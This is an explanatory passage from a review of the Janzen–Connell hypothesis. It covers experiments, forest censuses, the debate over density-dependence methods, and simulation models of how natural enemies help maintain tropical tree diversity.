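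Paine, Harms and colleagues (2008), in *Weak Competition Among Tropical Tree Seedlings*, tested for competition directly. If crowded seedlings take light, water or nutrients from each other, cutting some of them down should help the rest. The team chose the densest seedling patches they could find, beneath adults of *Brosimum alicastrum* and *Pouteria reticulata* on Barro Colorado Island and *Matisia cordata* at Cocha Cashu in Peru. In some plots they clipped seedlings at ground level until as few as 12 to 15 per square metre remained, and they left other plots at their natural density of 40 to 188 per square metre. The forest floor in the American tropics ordinarily has about four seedlings per square metre.

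Over 20 to 24 months, thinning did not make the remaining seedlings of any species grow faster, and *Pouteria* seedlings grew faster in the denser plots. Density reduced survival only for *Pouteria*, and only in plots with about 150 or more seedlings per square metre. Of the *Matisia* seedlings, 17% survived in the unthinned plots and 6% in the most heavily thinned, but this difference was no longer statistically significant by the end.

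The team also measured how much neighbouring seedlings overlapped. In dense *Matisia* plots, about half of the seedlings had leaves that touched no neighbour's leaves, and about half had no root overlap. In ordinary mixed plots, the typical seedling overlapped no neighbour above or below ground. Seedlings this small and this far apart can hardly compete, so competition among seedlings is unlikely to explain why other researchers find that crowded seedlings die more often in the forest.

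The study gives no evidence that enemies harmed seedlings in these plots. Disease that spreads between crowded seedlings should have killed more of them in the dense plots, and Paine and colleagues concluded that specialised pathogens had probably killed few. All the plots lay under adults of the same species, so enemies living on those adults could have harmed the seedlings equally at every density. The seedlings may also have been too old, since many were several months past the stage when damping-off is most dangerous.

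Apart from enemies, seedlings also face competition from adult trees. The canopy can reduce the light on the forest floor to less than 2% of full daylight, and experiments that cut the roots of surrounding trees show that adults also suppress seedlings below ground. Connell's root-cutting, however, did not help seedlings growing under adults of their own species.

Growing seedlings in pots can make competition look more important than it is in a forest. Pan, Hogan and colleagues (2024), in *Intraspecific variation in Janzen–Connell effect is mediated by stress and plant–soil feedbacks*, grew 384 seedlings of *Pometia pinnata*, a tree of south-west China, either alone or four to a pot. After 24 weeks with plenty of light and water, seedlings that shared a pot weighed about half as much as those grown alone. A researcher who varies the number of seedlings per pot to study disease will therefore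 also measure the effect of competition.

### Removing fungi, insects and mammals

Spraying pesticides on the forest floor shows how enemies affect whole groups of species. For *Pathogens and insect herbivores drive rainforest plant diversity and composition* (2014), Bagchi, Gallery and colleagues set up 36 stations in one hectare of the Chiquibul Forest Reserve in Belize. Each station had three traps for falling seeds and four plots for counting seedlings. Every week for 17 months, they sprayed one plot at each station with water, one with an insecticide and the other two with different fungicides.

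They measured diversity as the effective number of species, 1/Σ*p*², where *p* is each species' share of the individuals. Ten equally common species give a value of 10. If one of the ten makes up 91% of the seedlings and the other nine make up 1% each, the value falls to 1.2.

In plots sprayed with water, the effective number of species was twice as high among the seedlings as among the seeds that had fallen nearby. The species with the most seeds lost a larger share of them before the seedling stage. The fungicide Amistar reduced the effective number of species by about 16% compared with water. Neither Ridomil, a fungicide that mainly targets oomycetes, nor the insecticide had a significant effect on diversity.

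If seedlings in the water plots were twice as diverse as the seeds, the 16% drop means those in the Amistar plots were still about 1.7 times as diverse as the seeds. The fungicide removed about a third of the gain. Fungi that survived the spraying could explain the rest of the gain, but so could other causes. For example, plants that make huge numbers of seeds may put less into defending each one, and so lose more of them however crowded they are.

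Bagchi and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of crowding. For the 18 species with enough data, they plotted the number of seedlings against the number of seeds on logarithmic scales. If a seed's chance of becoming a seedling doesn't depend on crowding, the slope is 1. With a slope of 0.8, ten times as many seeds produce only about 6.3 times as many seedlings. In the water plots, the slope was below 1 for 13 species, significantly so for three, and the average across all 18 was significantly below 1. In the Amistar plots, the average was no longer significantly different from 1, though it may still have been lower. When the researchers simulated the seedlings that would have grown if crowding had no effect, the simulated plots were much less diverse than the real ones. Adding the measured effect of crowding brought their diversity close to that of the real plots.

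Crowding reduced recruitment most in the species with the most seeds. Mangan and colleagues found the strongest harm in the rarest species, but they ranked species by the number of adult trees. A species with few adults may produce many small seeds, so both results can be true.

The insecticide had the largest effect on seedling numbers, raising them to 2.7 times those in the water plots, and it changed which species were present. But it hardly changed diversity, because insects killed some species much more than others largely regardless of how crowded the seeds were. Such losses, like the constant death rates in the two-species model, give no species an advantage when it is rare.

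*Fungi, insects, and mammals differentially impact the diversity* reports much the same result from an experiment that kept fungi, insects, small mammals or large mammals out of separate plots and followed tropical seedlings. Only fungi killed more seedlings where density was higher, and only their exclusion reduced diversity. Insects slowed growth in crowded plots, but the effect depended on the total number of stems, not on how many belonged to the same species. Mammals did not cause harm that increased with density.

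Two further experiments limit how far these results apply. Krishnadas, Bagchi and colleagues (2018), in *Weaker plant-enemy interactions decrease tree seedling diversity with edge-effects*, worked in patches of wet forest among tea plantations in the Western Ghats of India. For 14 months they sprayed plots at 146 stations with fungicide, insecticide, both or neither. Fungicide reduced seedling diversity 90 to 100 metres from the forest edge. Neither pesticide made any difference within 60 metres of the edge, although the seeds that fell there were as diverse as those farther in.

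Near the edges, recruitment still fell with crowding, and the pesticides did not weaken this effect. Krishnadas and colleagues suggest that generalists such as rodents might be responsible. In the interior, the two pesticides together did not reduce diversity more than either one alone, which puzzled the team. Killing fungi and insects at once may let bacteria do more damage, and a fungicide can also kill the mycorrhizal fungi that help roots take up nutrients. Only 15 of the stations, on five sites, were in the forest interior, because the other patches became too steep or rocky that far in.

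In a temperate forest, fungicide and insecticide did not change the diversity of seedlings in each plot, according to *Tree species traits affect which natural enemies drive the Janzen-Connell effect*. But fungicide made the seedlings more similar in species to the adult trees around them. The fungi had evidently been preventing trees from being replaced by their own species in the same place, as Janzen and Connell described. A count of species in small plots can miss this effect because swapping one species for another leaves the count the same.

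All of these experiments measured seeds and seedlings in plots of a few square metres over months, and Comita and Stump are uncertain whether the added diversity carries over to adult trees.

### How specialised are the enemies?

Most natural enemies in tropical forests attack more than one species, and both insects and fungi tend to specialise on groups of related hosts, such as a genus or family. A plant can therefore suffer from enemies it shares with closely related neighbours. Ecologists call this a phylogenetic Janzen–Connell effect.

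Kinship only roughly predicts which trees share enemies, because related trees may have different chemical defences. Many species of the tree genus *Inga* grow in the same forests, and close relatives among them do not reliably have similar defences. Comita and Stump report that *Inga* species with similar chemistry share more of their insects, and that chemically similar neighbours reduce a tree's growth and survival. A rare species with unusual chemistry can therefore live in a forest full of its relatives and still escape their enemies.

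Some enemies attack many hosts but seriously damage only a few. Comita and Stump call this effective specialisation and cite a 2017 study by Sarmiento and colleagues as an example. *Distance and density dependence in two native Bornean dipterocarp species* describes work by Spear and Broders, which also found that generalist pathogens help maintain diversity in a tropical forest. Lists of which fungi occur on which trees will therefore understate how specialised the harm is. The experiments with swapped soil avoid this problem by measuring the combined harm that a tree's soil community does to each species.

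Some harm is specific even to the individual parent tree. In shade-house experiments on two tree species in south China, Liu and colleagues (2015) found that seedlings did worse in soil from under their own parent than in soil from under another adult of the same species. The soil did less harm to seedlings less closely related to the tree it came from, and sterilising it removed the difference. Eck and colleagues (2019) found that seedlings of *Virola surinamensis*, one of the species that Mangan's team had used in Panama, grew more slowly in soil from their mother tree.

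Pathogens this specialised should preserve genetic variety within a species, as Gillett thought, but they may do less to maintain the variety of species. If a fungus harms only the offspring and close relatives of one tree, a common species with many genotypes is in effect many rare ones, and a seedling can escape by landing under an unrelated adult of its own species.

More recent experiments suggest that such harm is not general. In *The role of genetic distance in modulating intraspecific plant–soil interactions*, Soria Penafiel, Zambrano and colleagues (2026) planted 3,568 seeds of eight tree species in north-west Ecuador. They grew each parent's offspring in sterilised soil, to which they added live soil from the parent, live soil from another adult of the same species, or no live soil. They also measured the genetic distance between the parent and the tree that supplied the soil.

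Across all eight species, genetic distance affected survival but had no detectable effect on growth. *Castilla tunu* survived better in soil from other adults than in its parent's soil, where its odds of survival were about a third as high. The palm *Wettinia aequalis* grew better in soil from other adults, while *Inga marginata* grew better in its parent's soil, perhaps because beneficial microbes there suit its genotype. The other five species showed no clear difference. The team compared the two kinds of soil for survival and for growth in each species, and about one of these 16 comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

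Results from a field experiment were even less consistent. Eck, Hernández Hassan and Comita (2024), in *Intraspecific plant–soil feedback in four tropical tree species is inconsistent*, transplanted 373 seedlings of four species on Barro Colorado Island, some under their mother and some under another adult of the same species. After four months, *Ormosia macrocalyx* seedlings had survived better under the other adults, but *Virola surinamensis* seedlings had survived better under their mother, the reverse of what the shade-house result predicted. Three months later, both differences had disappeared. Only 126 seedlings, 21 of them *Virola*, survived to the end of the experiment, which included a severe drought, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But a large and lasting effect of the parent's soil on survival in the forest should still have left some sign.

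### When is the harm greatest?

In 2014 Comita and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of separate studies, of experiments that varied the distance to adult plants or the density of seeds and seedlings. According to Comita and Stump, the results largely supported the predictions of the Janzen–Connell hypothesis. The results also fitted Janzen's expectation that effects would be stronger in wet climates, but the studies did not isolate the effect of enemies, so competition or some other cause could explain the difference between wet and dry places.

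Xiaoyang Song and colleagues found less support in a larger meta-analysis in 2021. Across all the experiments, they found little evidence that distance or density affected survival, and the results varied widely between species. Distance clearly mattered for seedlings but not for seeds, and the seed result agrees with Connell's experiment in Queensland. Animals that eat seeds can often travel farther than soil microbes, so a seed gains less than a seedling does from being a few metres farther from its parent.

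Light and water also affect how severe the harm is, as the *Pometia* experiment in China shows. Pan and colleagues took seeds and soil from two forests. They added 50 grams of soil from under adult trees to some pots and 50 grams of subsoil from a plantation to others. With plenty of light and water, seedlings weighed less with soil from their home forest than with the subsoil, by about 24% for one forest and about 22% for the other.

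In shade like that of the forest floor, the reduction for the first group rose to about 62%. In the second group, shade did not detectably change the harm, but dry soil eliminated it. Soil from the other forest harmed seedlings from the first group about as much as their home soil did, but it had no clear effect on the second group when they grew alone with enough water and light. The same tree species can therefore be harmed strongly or not at all, depending on where the seed came from and how wet and bright its site is.

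Seedlings can continue to survive less well near a tree of their own species for at least five years after the tree dies. *Memories of Trees Past* (2025) found this by following seedlings for three years in three forests, near living trees and near trees that had died up to seven years earlier. In most species, the harm from being near a dead tree of the same species was greater than the harm from being near a living or dead tree of another species.

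When a large tree dies and lets in light, the seedlings there compete to replace it. If the tree's enemies remain in the soil, its own species is less likely to win, at least among seedlings that grow up in the first few years. Lingering enemies can also bias tests for the Janzen–Connell effect. If researchers assume that every place without a living adult is free of its enemies, their comparison sites will include some where an adult died recently, and they will underestimate the harm near living adults.

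The researchers also put their measurements into a model of a whole community. Niche and fitness differences between species both persisted after trees died. The lasting harm could help species coexist, but the fitness differences often outweighed this effect, and the most likely outcome in the model was that some species excluded others.

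## How strong is the effect in living forests, and which species feel it most?

Ecologists use repeated censuses to estimate how much harm wild trees suffer over the long term from neighbours of their own species, because experiments in pots and small plots last only months or a few years. In the plots of the Forest Global Earth Observatory (ForestGEO), the Smithsonian Institution's network of research forests, botanists map, measure and identify every free-standing woody stem at least 1 centimetre thick at a height of 1.3 metres. About five years later they return and record which trees have died. Researchers then use the map to compare the death rates of saplings that had many neighbours of their own species at the first census and saplings that had few.

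### Separating the harm from crowding

Conspecific negative density dependence (CNDD) gives other species room only when it is stabilizing, meaning that a neighbour of the same species harms a plant more than a neighbour of another species would. Hülsmann, Chisholm and Hartig (2021), in *Is Variation in Conspecific Negative Density Dependence Driving Tree Diversity Patterns at Large Scales?*, point out that many early studies measured only the effect of same-species neighbours, so their results might reflect ordinary crowding.

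Researchers can isolate the extra harm by holding total crowding constant. Let *C* be the crowding around a sapling from its own species, *H* the crowding from other species, and *m* the sapling's annual death rate. A simple model is

log *m* = *a* + *cC* + *hH*

Here *c* and *h* measure the harm from each kind of neighbour. If *T* is total crowding, *C* + *H*, the same equation becomes

log *m* = *a* + (*c* − *h*)*C* + *hT*

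The number in front of *C* is now the effect of replacing a neighbour of another species with an equally large one of the sapling's own species. Researchers can directly estimate this effect, which is called stabilizing CNDD.

Estimating *c* and *h* separately can mislead. Suppose a neighbour of the same species raises the death rate by 5% and a neighbour of another species by 2%, each with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Only the first range excludes zero, so only neighbours of the same species appear to do harm. But the difference between the two effects is 3 points with a margin of about 4, so it could also be zero. Hülsmann, Chisholm and Hartig found that many studies either did not compare the two effects or compared them without testing the difference.

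### How miscounted adults can imitate harm

Repeated censuses take years, so some researchers have used a single census instead. They divide a plot into squares and count the adults and saplings of a species in each. If crowding does no harm, a square with four times as many adults should have four times as many saplings. Researchers treat a shortfall in crowded squares as a sign of CNDD. An advantage of this method is that the number of saplings reflects everything that has happened to them since they were seeds, including the stages at which enemies do the most damage.

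The weakness is that the adults in a square are not always the parents of its saplings. Some parents have died, and others stand outside the square. The seeds of some adults inside it may have landed elsewhere.

In an invented example, every parent tree produces exactly 10 saplings, however crowded it is. Half the squares contain the offspring of 2 parents and half the offspring of 8. The errors make the adult count half the true number of parents in some squares and twice the true number in others, equally often.

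| True number of parents | Adults counted | Saplings | Saplings per adult counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 8 | 16 | 80 | 5 |

A researcher who sees only the last three columns finds 20 saplings per adult where there is one adult, an average of 12.5 where there are four, and 5 where there are sixteen. Crowding seems to kill most of the offspring, although it kills none. On logarithmic scales, the line relating saplings to adults should have a slope of 1, but here it has a slope of 0.5. Statisticians call this flattening regression dilution. If the errors are unrelated to the true numbers, the slope is

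*V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of the true numbers and *E* the variance of the errors, both on the logarithmic scale. In the example the two are equal.

This error affects rare species more. When a species has only one or two adults in a square, a single dead parent can halve the count, but the same mistake hardly matters among dozens. If the squares held the offspring of 10 or 40 parents and the count were off by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2, the slope would be about 0.94. Comparing these two species would suggest that crowding harms the rare one far more, though it harms neither. Tropical forests contain many more rare species than temperate ones, so the error could also make crowding look more harmful in the tropics.

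In a study of deaths, the same errors tend to hide real harm, whereas in the comparison of saplings with adults they make harm appear where there is none. If neighbours of the same species do no harm, the line relating deaths to the number of those neighbours is flat, and errors in that number make a sloping line flatter. If the errors are as large as the true variation, as in the table, a real 4% increase in mortality per neighbour would appear as roughly 2%.

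### The dispute over 24 forests

In *Plant diversity increases with the strength of negative density dependence at the global scale* (2017), LaManna and colleagues compared saplings with adults, using data on more than 3,000 species and nearly 2.4 million trees in 24 plots around the world. They reported that CNDD was stronger in tropical than in temperate forests, and that in the tropics it was stronger for rare species than for common ones. In temperate forests, they found it was equal or weaker for rare species.

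If these results were correct, they would support Janzen's expectation that enemies help explain why tropical forests have more tree species. Washington University in St. Louis, where LaManna worked, reported in *Global forest network cracks the case of tropical biodiversity* that the data showed the pattern the Janzen–Connell mechanism should produce but did not reveal which organisms, if any, were responsible.

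In 2018, Ryan Chisholm and Tak Fung argued that the method was systematically biased, and found no trend with latitude when they used another one. Hülsmann and Hartig (2018), in *Comment on "Plant diversity increases with the strength of negative density dependence"*, argued that the link with rarity might be an artefact and that several other processes could explain the trend with latitude. They simulated forests that differed in seed dispersal, habitat preference and number of saplings per adult. In some of these forests, the method falsely detected strong CNDD among rare species.

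LaManna, Mangan and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Comment on “Plant diversity increases”*, objected that seeds travelled too far in those simulations, where some or all of the saplings landed at random anywhere in a 50-hectare plot. The few adults of a rare species are far apart, so a sapling that lands at random is usually far from all of them, as it would be if enemies had killed all the saplings near adults. On Barro Colorado Island, the average seed travels only about 28 metres.

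LaManna and colleagues then ran their own simulation, which kept each adult at its mapped position and scattered saplings around it at an average distance of 30 metres. In another version, the distance depended on the species' height. Neither version included harm from crowding, and the method correctly gave values close to zero for both rare and common species. The values in the real forests were stronger and still showed the two patterns. They also argued that a bias against rare species should have appeared at every latitude, but they had found stronger harm to rare species only in the tropics.

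The two sides also disagreed about squares that contained saplings but no adults. LaManna's team had added a small number, called an offset, to the adult count in these squares to keep the saplings in the analysis. Hülsmann and Hartig suspected that this created a bias. LaManna and colleagues replied that the saplings were on average 27 metres from the nearest adult, close enough to be its offspring, and that dropping them would also bias the result. Adding the offset to every square did not change the two patterns, and neither did a method that weighted adults by distance and needed no offset. In a separate response to Chisholm and Fung, the team reported that the distance-weighted method supported the original results and that Chisholm and Fung's own method was strongly biased.

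The simulations answered the objection about seed dispersal better than the objection about missing parents. As Hülsmann, Chisholm and Hartig pointed out in their 2021 review, every simulated sapling came from an adult on the map, but a real sapling may have outlived its parent or come from a tree outside the plot. They accepted that weighting adults by distance was an improvement, but added that seed dispersal distances are not accurately known for most of the species. Simulations by the critics had shown that such errors could produce the reported patterns in forests with no CNDD. This means that counts from a single census could not establish the patterns, not that the patterns were false.

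Researchers from both sides of the dispute later wrote a joint paper on how to define and interpret these effects. In *Consequences of Local Conspecific Density Effects for Plant Diversity and Community Dynamics*, LaManna, Hartig and colleagues (2024) recommend comparing the harm from a plant's own species with the harm from other species. They also warn that harm to individual plants does not necessarily slow the growth of the whole population.

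### Sapling deaths at 23 sites

*Latitudinal patterns in stabilizing density dependence of forest communities* (Hülsmann, Chisholm and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem with the adult counts by studying sapling deaths. It uses repeated censuses from 23 ForestGEO sites, from the tropics to the temperate zone, with plots that cover 6 to 52 hectares and contain between about 10,000 and 500,000 mapped trees each. The team recorded whether each sapling, defined as a tree with a trunk 1 to 10 centimetres thick, was still alive at the next census.

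The researchers measured crowding by adding up the cross-sectional area of all the trunks within 30 metres of a sapling, giving less weight to trees farther away. They tried several ways of reducing the weight with distance and kept the one that best predicted deaths. With that weighting, a tree 10 metres away counts for about 4% as much as one right beside the sapling when measuring crowding by its own species, and about 56% as much when measuring total crowding. The extra harm from a sapling's own species therefore seems to be concentrated within a few metres, while the effects of general crowding reach farther.

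For each species at each site, the team fitted a model of the form

log *m* = *a* + *f*(*C*) + *g*(*T*) + *s*(size)

The functions *f*, *g* and *s* can be curves, because the harm from each additional neighbour may shrink as neighbours accumulate. The model also allowed for differences in the time between censuses. To estimate a separate curve for a species, the team required at least 20 deaths, at least 20 survivors and enough variation in crowding. About 63% of the species did not meet these conditions or could not be fitted, so the team combined them at each site into a group of rare trees and a group of rare shrubs. This left 2,534 species or groups. When the team combined their estimates, it gave more weight to the more precise ones.

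The team then calculated how much a sapling's risk of death would rise if it had one more neighbour of its own species, 2 centimetres thick and 1 metre away, with total crowding unchanged. On average, annual mortality rose by 0.41% in the tropics (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 0.51%) and by 0.26% in temperate forests (0.06% to 0.47%). These are relative increases, so if 2% of saplings die each year, a 0.41% increase raises the rate to about 2.008%.

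The average effect was harmful at 22 of the 23 sites. The exception was Santa Cruz in California, where saplings survived slightly better near their own species.

The increases are small partly because a stem 2 centimetres thick is a small neighbour, with a hundredth of the cross-section of a tree 20 centimetres thick. The team chose it because even rare species had neighbours of that size, so the models did not have to predict effects outside the range of the data. They also calculated the effect of a more typical difference in how crowded saplings are by their own species, from the lower to the upper quartile, a range that covers the middle half of each species' saplings. This difference raised annual mortality by 6.64%, with an interval of 2.80% to 10.62%.

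An increase of 6.64% would turn a death rate of 2% a year into about 2.13%. Over 50 years, 34% of the saplings would survive instead of 36%. The difference was much larger in Connell's planting experiment, where seedlings under their own species died more than twice as often as the others. Saplings have already survived the stages at which enemies kill the most plants, so their deaths are probably only part of the harm that a species suffers from its own abundance. Errors in measuring crowding probably also made the estimates too low.

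### Is the effect stronger in the tropics?

Hülsmann and colleagues found no significant trend with latitude. If latitude made no difference, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 17% of the time. They got the same result when they measured absolute instead of relative changes in mortality, measured the effect of the first neighbour of the same species, or removed the 99 most influential estimates.

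The researchers also tested whether their method could create an effect where none existed. When they shuffled either the records of which trees had died within each species or the amount of crowding, the estimated harm fell almost to zero at every latitude.

The effect may still differ between tropical and temperate forests, even though the trend is not significant. The data include far fewer temperate species than tropical ones, so the temperate estimate is less precise. Given the uncertainty in the estimated trend, the effect in the tropics could be anywhere from about 0.06 percentage points weaker to 0.36 points stronger than in temperate forests. At the upper end of that range, the tropical effect would be several times as strong, but the most likely difference is small compared with the differences between species.

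The result also doesn't directly contradict the 2017 study, because sapling deaths and numbers of saplings per adult measure different things. Enemies could kill many more seeds and seedlings in the tropics without making saplings die faster there. LaManna (2024), in *Uncovering drivers of global tree diversity*, argues that differences at several life stages might add up to a stronger trend. But according to Hülsmann, Chisholm and Hartig, combined analyses of seed and seedling experiments had not found a trend with latitude either. The evidence for such a trend came mainly from comparing saplings with adults, the method most open to false positives.

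The effect varied much more among species at the same site than between the average forests of different regions. In most forests, the standard deviation among species was about as large as the average effect, even after the team removed the variation due to measurement error. For a typical tropical site, the average effect in the team's model is about 0.41%, and the standard deviation among species is about 0.54 percentage points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, more than a fifth of the species do better beside their own kind than beside other species.

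These differences were as large in the tropics as elsewhere. Hülsmann and colleagues had thought they might be smaller there, which would have made it easier for CNDD to maintain diversity. Some of the variation may be temporary, because outbreaks of insects and disease come and go. A species that suffered badly between two censuses may suffer less over a century.

### More harm per neighbour, but fewer neighbours

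The average effect did not vary clearly with latitude, but its relationship with abundance did. In the tropics, one extra neighbour raised the annual mortality of a species with one tree per hectare by 0.76%, and that of a species with 100 trees per hectare by 0.30%. In temperate forests, the increases were 0.18% and 0.27%, which did not differ significantly.

Comita and colleagues (2010), in *Asymmetric density dependence shapes species abundances in a tropical tree community*, had already found that rare species on Barro Colorado Island suffer more from neighbours of their own kind than common ones do. Results from other single forests conflict. Some show more harm to common species, and others show no link between harm and abundance. Hülsmann and colleagues attribute this to large differences between sites, which also appear in their own data.

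The finding supports the second claim LaManna's team made in 2017, that rare species are more sensitive in the tropics but not in temperate forests. Hülsmann and Hartig had argued that this link might come from miscounted adults. The link has now reappeared in an analysis led by Hülsmann, which used a method in which such errors should weaken the effect. When the team shuffled the records of deaths, rare species still appeared slightly more sensitive, but this leftover bias was far too small to explain the result.

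The link with abundance is only a tendency, however. Adding abundance to a model that already included latitude, and letting its effect vary with latitude, lowered the standard deviation among species only from about 0.54 to 0.53 percentage points, so abundance explains little of the variation. The rarest species also contribute little to the pattern individually, because the team had to study them in groups.

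At first sight, greater harm to rare species seems to contradict the idea that enemies favour them. But the figures describe the harm from one neighbour, and a common species has many more neighbours of its own kind. If trees stood at random, a sapling of a species with 100 trees per hectare would have about three others of its species within 10 metres. For a species with one tree per hectare, the average would be 0.03. Multiplying the number of neighbours by the harm from each gives

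100 × 0.30 = 30 for the common species

1 × 0.76 = 0.76 for the rare species

The common species would carry about 40 times the total burden of the rare one. Real trees grow in clumps because most seeds fall near the parent, so a rare species has more neighbours of its own kind than this calculation assumes. Even so, its total burden would be smaller than the common species' unless it had at least 40% as many such neighbours. The census data are consistent with this, because the gap between a species' lower and upper quartiles of crowding tends to be wider for more abundant species.

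The apparent contradiction also comes from comparing different species, whereas the rare-species advantage applies within one species as its abundance changes. In the two-species model, sensitivity limits how common a species can become but does not stop it from increasing when rare. Fricke (2017) cites simulations with the same result, in which species with stronger CNDD settle at lower abundances.

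Strong CNDD might protect species that are already rare. Suppose two species each have 50 trees in a plot and a growth rate of zero at that number. In one species, every additional tree lowers the growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, and in the other by 0.01. If each loses half its trees, the first species' growth rate rises to 2.5% and the second's to 0.25%, so the first recovers much faster and is less likely to die out by chance. LaManna and colleagues made this argument in 2018 in reply to Hülsmann and Hartig, who had suggested that strong CNDD would make rare species more likely to die out. The argument depends on the enemies becoming scarce along with their host, which happens less reliably if most seeds fall close to their parents.

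LaManna sees the 2024 results as grounds for revising the Janzen–Connell hypothesis rather than abandoning it. About two-thirds of the species analyzed had abundances at which the effect was significantly stronger in the tropics. He suggests that enemies could therefore preserve many rare species there, if they also hold common species somewhat in check.

That condition matters because in the two-species model a rare species gains room only if the common one limits itself. For species with 100 trees per hectare, Hülsmann and colleagues found no difference in the strength of CNDD between tropical and temperate forests. Stronger harm among rare tropical species may help them recover from losses, but it does not give them more room than rare species have elsewhere. Likewise, in *Negative density dependence is stronger in resource-rich environments*, a temperate study of 38 woody species, CNDD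 made communities more diverse when it was stronger for common species, but not when it was stronger for rare ones.

### Does sensitivity make species rare?

Hülsmann and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the tropical pattern is that CNDD controls how common species become, so the most sensitive species stay rare. Mangan's soil experiments in Panama, in which the rarest species had the strongest feedback, fit this explanation. In temperate forests, other processes, such as storms, fires or seeds arriving from elsewhere, might influence abundance more and hide the effect.

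Sensitivity alone would not explain how rare some species are. In the two-species model, a species that suffers 2.5 times as much harm from each neighbour, but is otherwise equal, settles at 40% of the other's abundance. The rare species in the 2024 estimates suffer about 2.5 times as much as the common ones but are 100 times rarer. Sapling deaths are only part of the harm, so the true difference in sensitivity may be greater. If it is not, most of the difference in abundance must come from other causes, such as slow growth, a scarce habitat or chance.

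Another possibility is that some trait makes species both rare and sensitive. For example, fast-growing, short-lived species tend to be rarer and may put fewer resources into defence. Hülsmann and colleagues tested this by adding each species' growth rate, survival rate and maximum size to the model. The link between rarity and sensitivity in the tropics remained just as clear, so these traits probably do not explain it, although others might.

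Rarity could also make a species more sensitive. If rare species have less varied resistance genes, as Marden and colleagues found in Panama, each additional neighbour of the same species is more dangerous to them. But that study covered only six species, too few to show how common this is among thousands. It is also unclear why this should happen only in the tropics, although the temperate estimates for rare species are too imprecise to rule it out there.

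Hülsmann and colleagues also raise the possibility that common species suffer heavily from disease that the census cannot detect. Suppose a fungus has spread everywhere a common species grows and kills 3% of its saplings each year. Saplings with one neighbour of their own species then die as often as those with ten, so the analysis finds no effect of crowding. Yet the species' annual sapling survival would rise by 3 percentage points if it became rare enough for the fungus to disappear. A rare species' fungus lives only around its scattered adults, so saplings near them die more often than saplings elsewhere, and the analysis detects the harm. If so, rare species might be no more sensitive than common ones.

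A species that is common in one forest and rare in another could help separate these explanations. If sensitivity is a fixed trait that determines how common a species becomes, each neighbour of the same species should do about as much harm in both forests. If rarity causes the sensitivity, or if disease has spread throughout the common population, each neighbour should do more harm where the species is rare. Treating the soil or spraying fungicide could distinguish the last two cases. If disease is everywhere in the common population, the treatment should help its saplings whether or not they have such neighbours.

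## Is the effect strong enough to keep hundreds of species together?

To test whether the rare-species advantage can offset the fitness differences among hundreds of species, ecologists use models in which many species compete for the gaps that dying trees leave. Their estimates of how many species can persist range from a handful to more than a thousand.

### A dozen species or a thousand

In 1980 the ecologist Stephen Hubbell asked how many species could persist if no young tree could establish too close to an adult of its own species. *Tropical forests can maintain hyperdiversity because of enemies* (Levi, Barfield and colleagues, 2019) reports that minimum distances of one, two and three crown diameters support only 3, 7 and 12 species, respectively, at equilibrium.

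The same numbers are the solutions to a packing problem. On a regular grid where every tree has six neighbours, three species can fill every position without any tree standing next to its own kind. Keeping trees of the same species more than two steps apart takes seven species, and more than three steps takes 12. Once a forest has that many species, they can fill every gap, so no place is left that only a new species could take.

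But Becker and colleagues objected in 1985 that a forest that starts with hundreds of species might lose the surplus so slowly that the equilibrium hardly matters. They showed that extinctions take longer when enemies are present, but they could not say whether the delay was long enough to explain tropical diversity.

Levi and colleagues simulated square grids of 40,000 to 2.56 million trees. At each step, one tree dies at random, and a tree chosen at random from anywhere in the forest supplies the replacement. If a tree of that species already stands too close to the gap, the program rejects the choice and draws again. The exclusion zone around the gap contains *E* trees, counting the dead one. With *E* = 1, the only rule is that a tree cannot replace one of its own species. A zone that reaches one crown width beyond the gap gives *E* = 9, two crown widths give 25 and three give 49. In 5%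 of cases, the program accepts a species that the zone should exclude.

Each simulation ran for 200 billion tree replacements. If a tree lives for about 200 years, that is a billion years for the smallest forest and 15.6 million for the largest. Without an exclusion zone, the forests drifted towards a single species. With a zone of one crown width or more, the largest forest kept all 1,000 of its starting species. When it started with 3,000, the number fell but stayed above 1,000. On a smaller grid, runs that began with 1,000 and 3,000 species approached the same number of species.

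When the program let in excluded species half the time, the forests lost species faster than with complete exclusion, but even a zone of one tree preserved far more species than no zone.

Forest size matters because only chance can eliminate a species in this model. If 300 species share 160,000 trees, each has about 530 on average, but in the largest forest each has about 8,500. Eliminating a species then takes a longer run of bad luck, and a species that starts to decline gains an advantage that helps it recover.

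Levi and colleagues concluded that Janzen–Connell effects alone can maintain most tropical tree diversity. But their model gives every species the same birth and death rates and lets seeds reach any gap in the forest. The simulated species also ended up much more equal in abundance than real ones, which suggests that real species differ in ways the model leaves out.

### How much does rarity help?

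The size of the advantage follows from the rules. In a forest of *S* equally common species and one very rare species whose share of the trees is *f*, the rare species loses a tree with probability *f* each time a tree dies. The exclusion zone almost never keeps it out of the gap, because it almost never has another of its own trees nearby.

The rare species gains a tree if the program draws it. On the first draw the probability is *f*. But the *E* trees in the zone exclude their own species, and if these are *E* different species, the program draws one of them with a probability of about *E*/(*S* − 1). It then draws again, which gives the rare species another chance. Adding up all the chances gives

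*f* × (1 + *E*/(*S* − 1) + (*E*/(*S* − 1))² + …) = *f* × (*S* − 1)/(*S* − *E* − 1)

Dividing this by the probability of a loss, *f*, gives the rare-species advantage:

(*S* − 1)/(*S* − *E* − 1)

With a zone of nine trees and 100 species, the rare species' advantage is 99/90, or 1.10, so it gains 110 trees for every 100 it loses. The advantage falls to 299/290, or about 1.03, with 300 species and to less than 1.01 with 1,000. It shrinks because the nine species excluded from each gap are a smaller share of the competitors when there are more species. A species twice as common as the others has a matching disadvantage, gaining about 90 trees for every 100 it loses in a forest of 100 species and 97 in a forest of 300.

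An advantage of 3% is enough to counter chance in a large forest, but it can offset only small differences between species. Suppose the seedlings of one species are 5% less likely than others to fill a gap. Among 300 species, its ratio of gains to losses when rare is 0.95 × 1.03, or about 0.98, so it declines. At that rate, a population of 1,000 trees would fall to one in about 330 generations, or 66,000 years, which is very short compared with the millions of years in the simulations.

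The species can hold on only if 0.95 × (*S* − 1)/(*S* − 10) is greater than 1, which requires about 180 species or fewer. In general, a species that is worse at filling gaps by a fraction *d* persists only if

*S* < 1 + *E*/*d*

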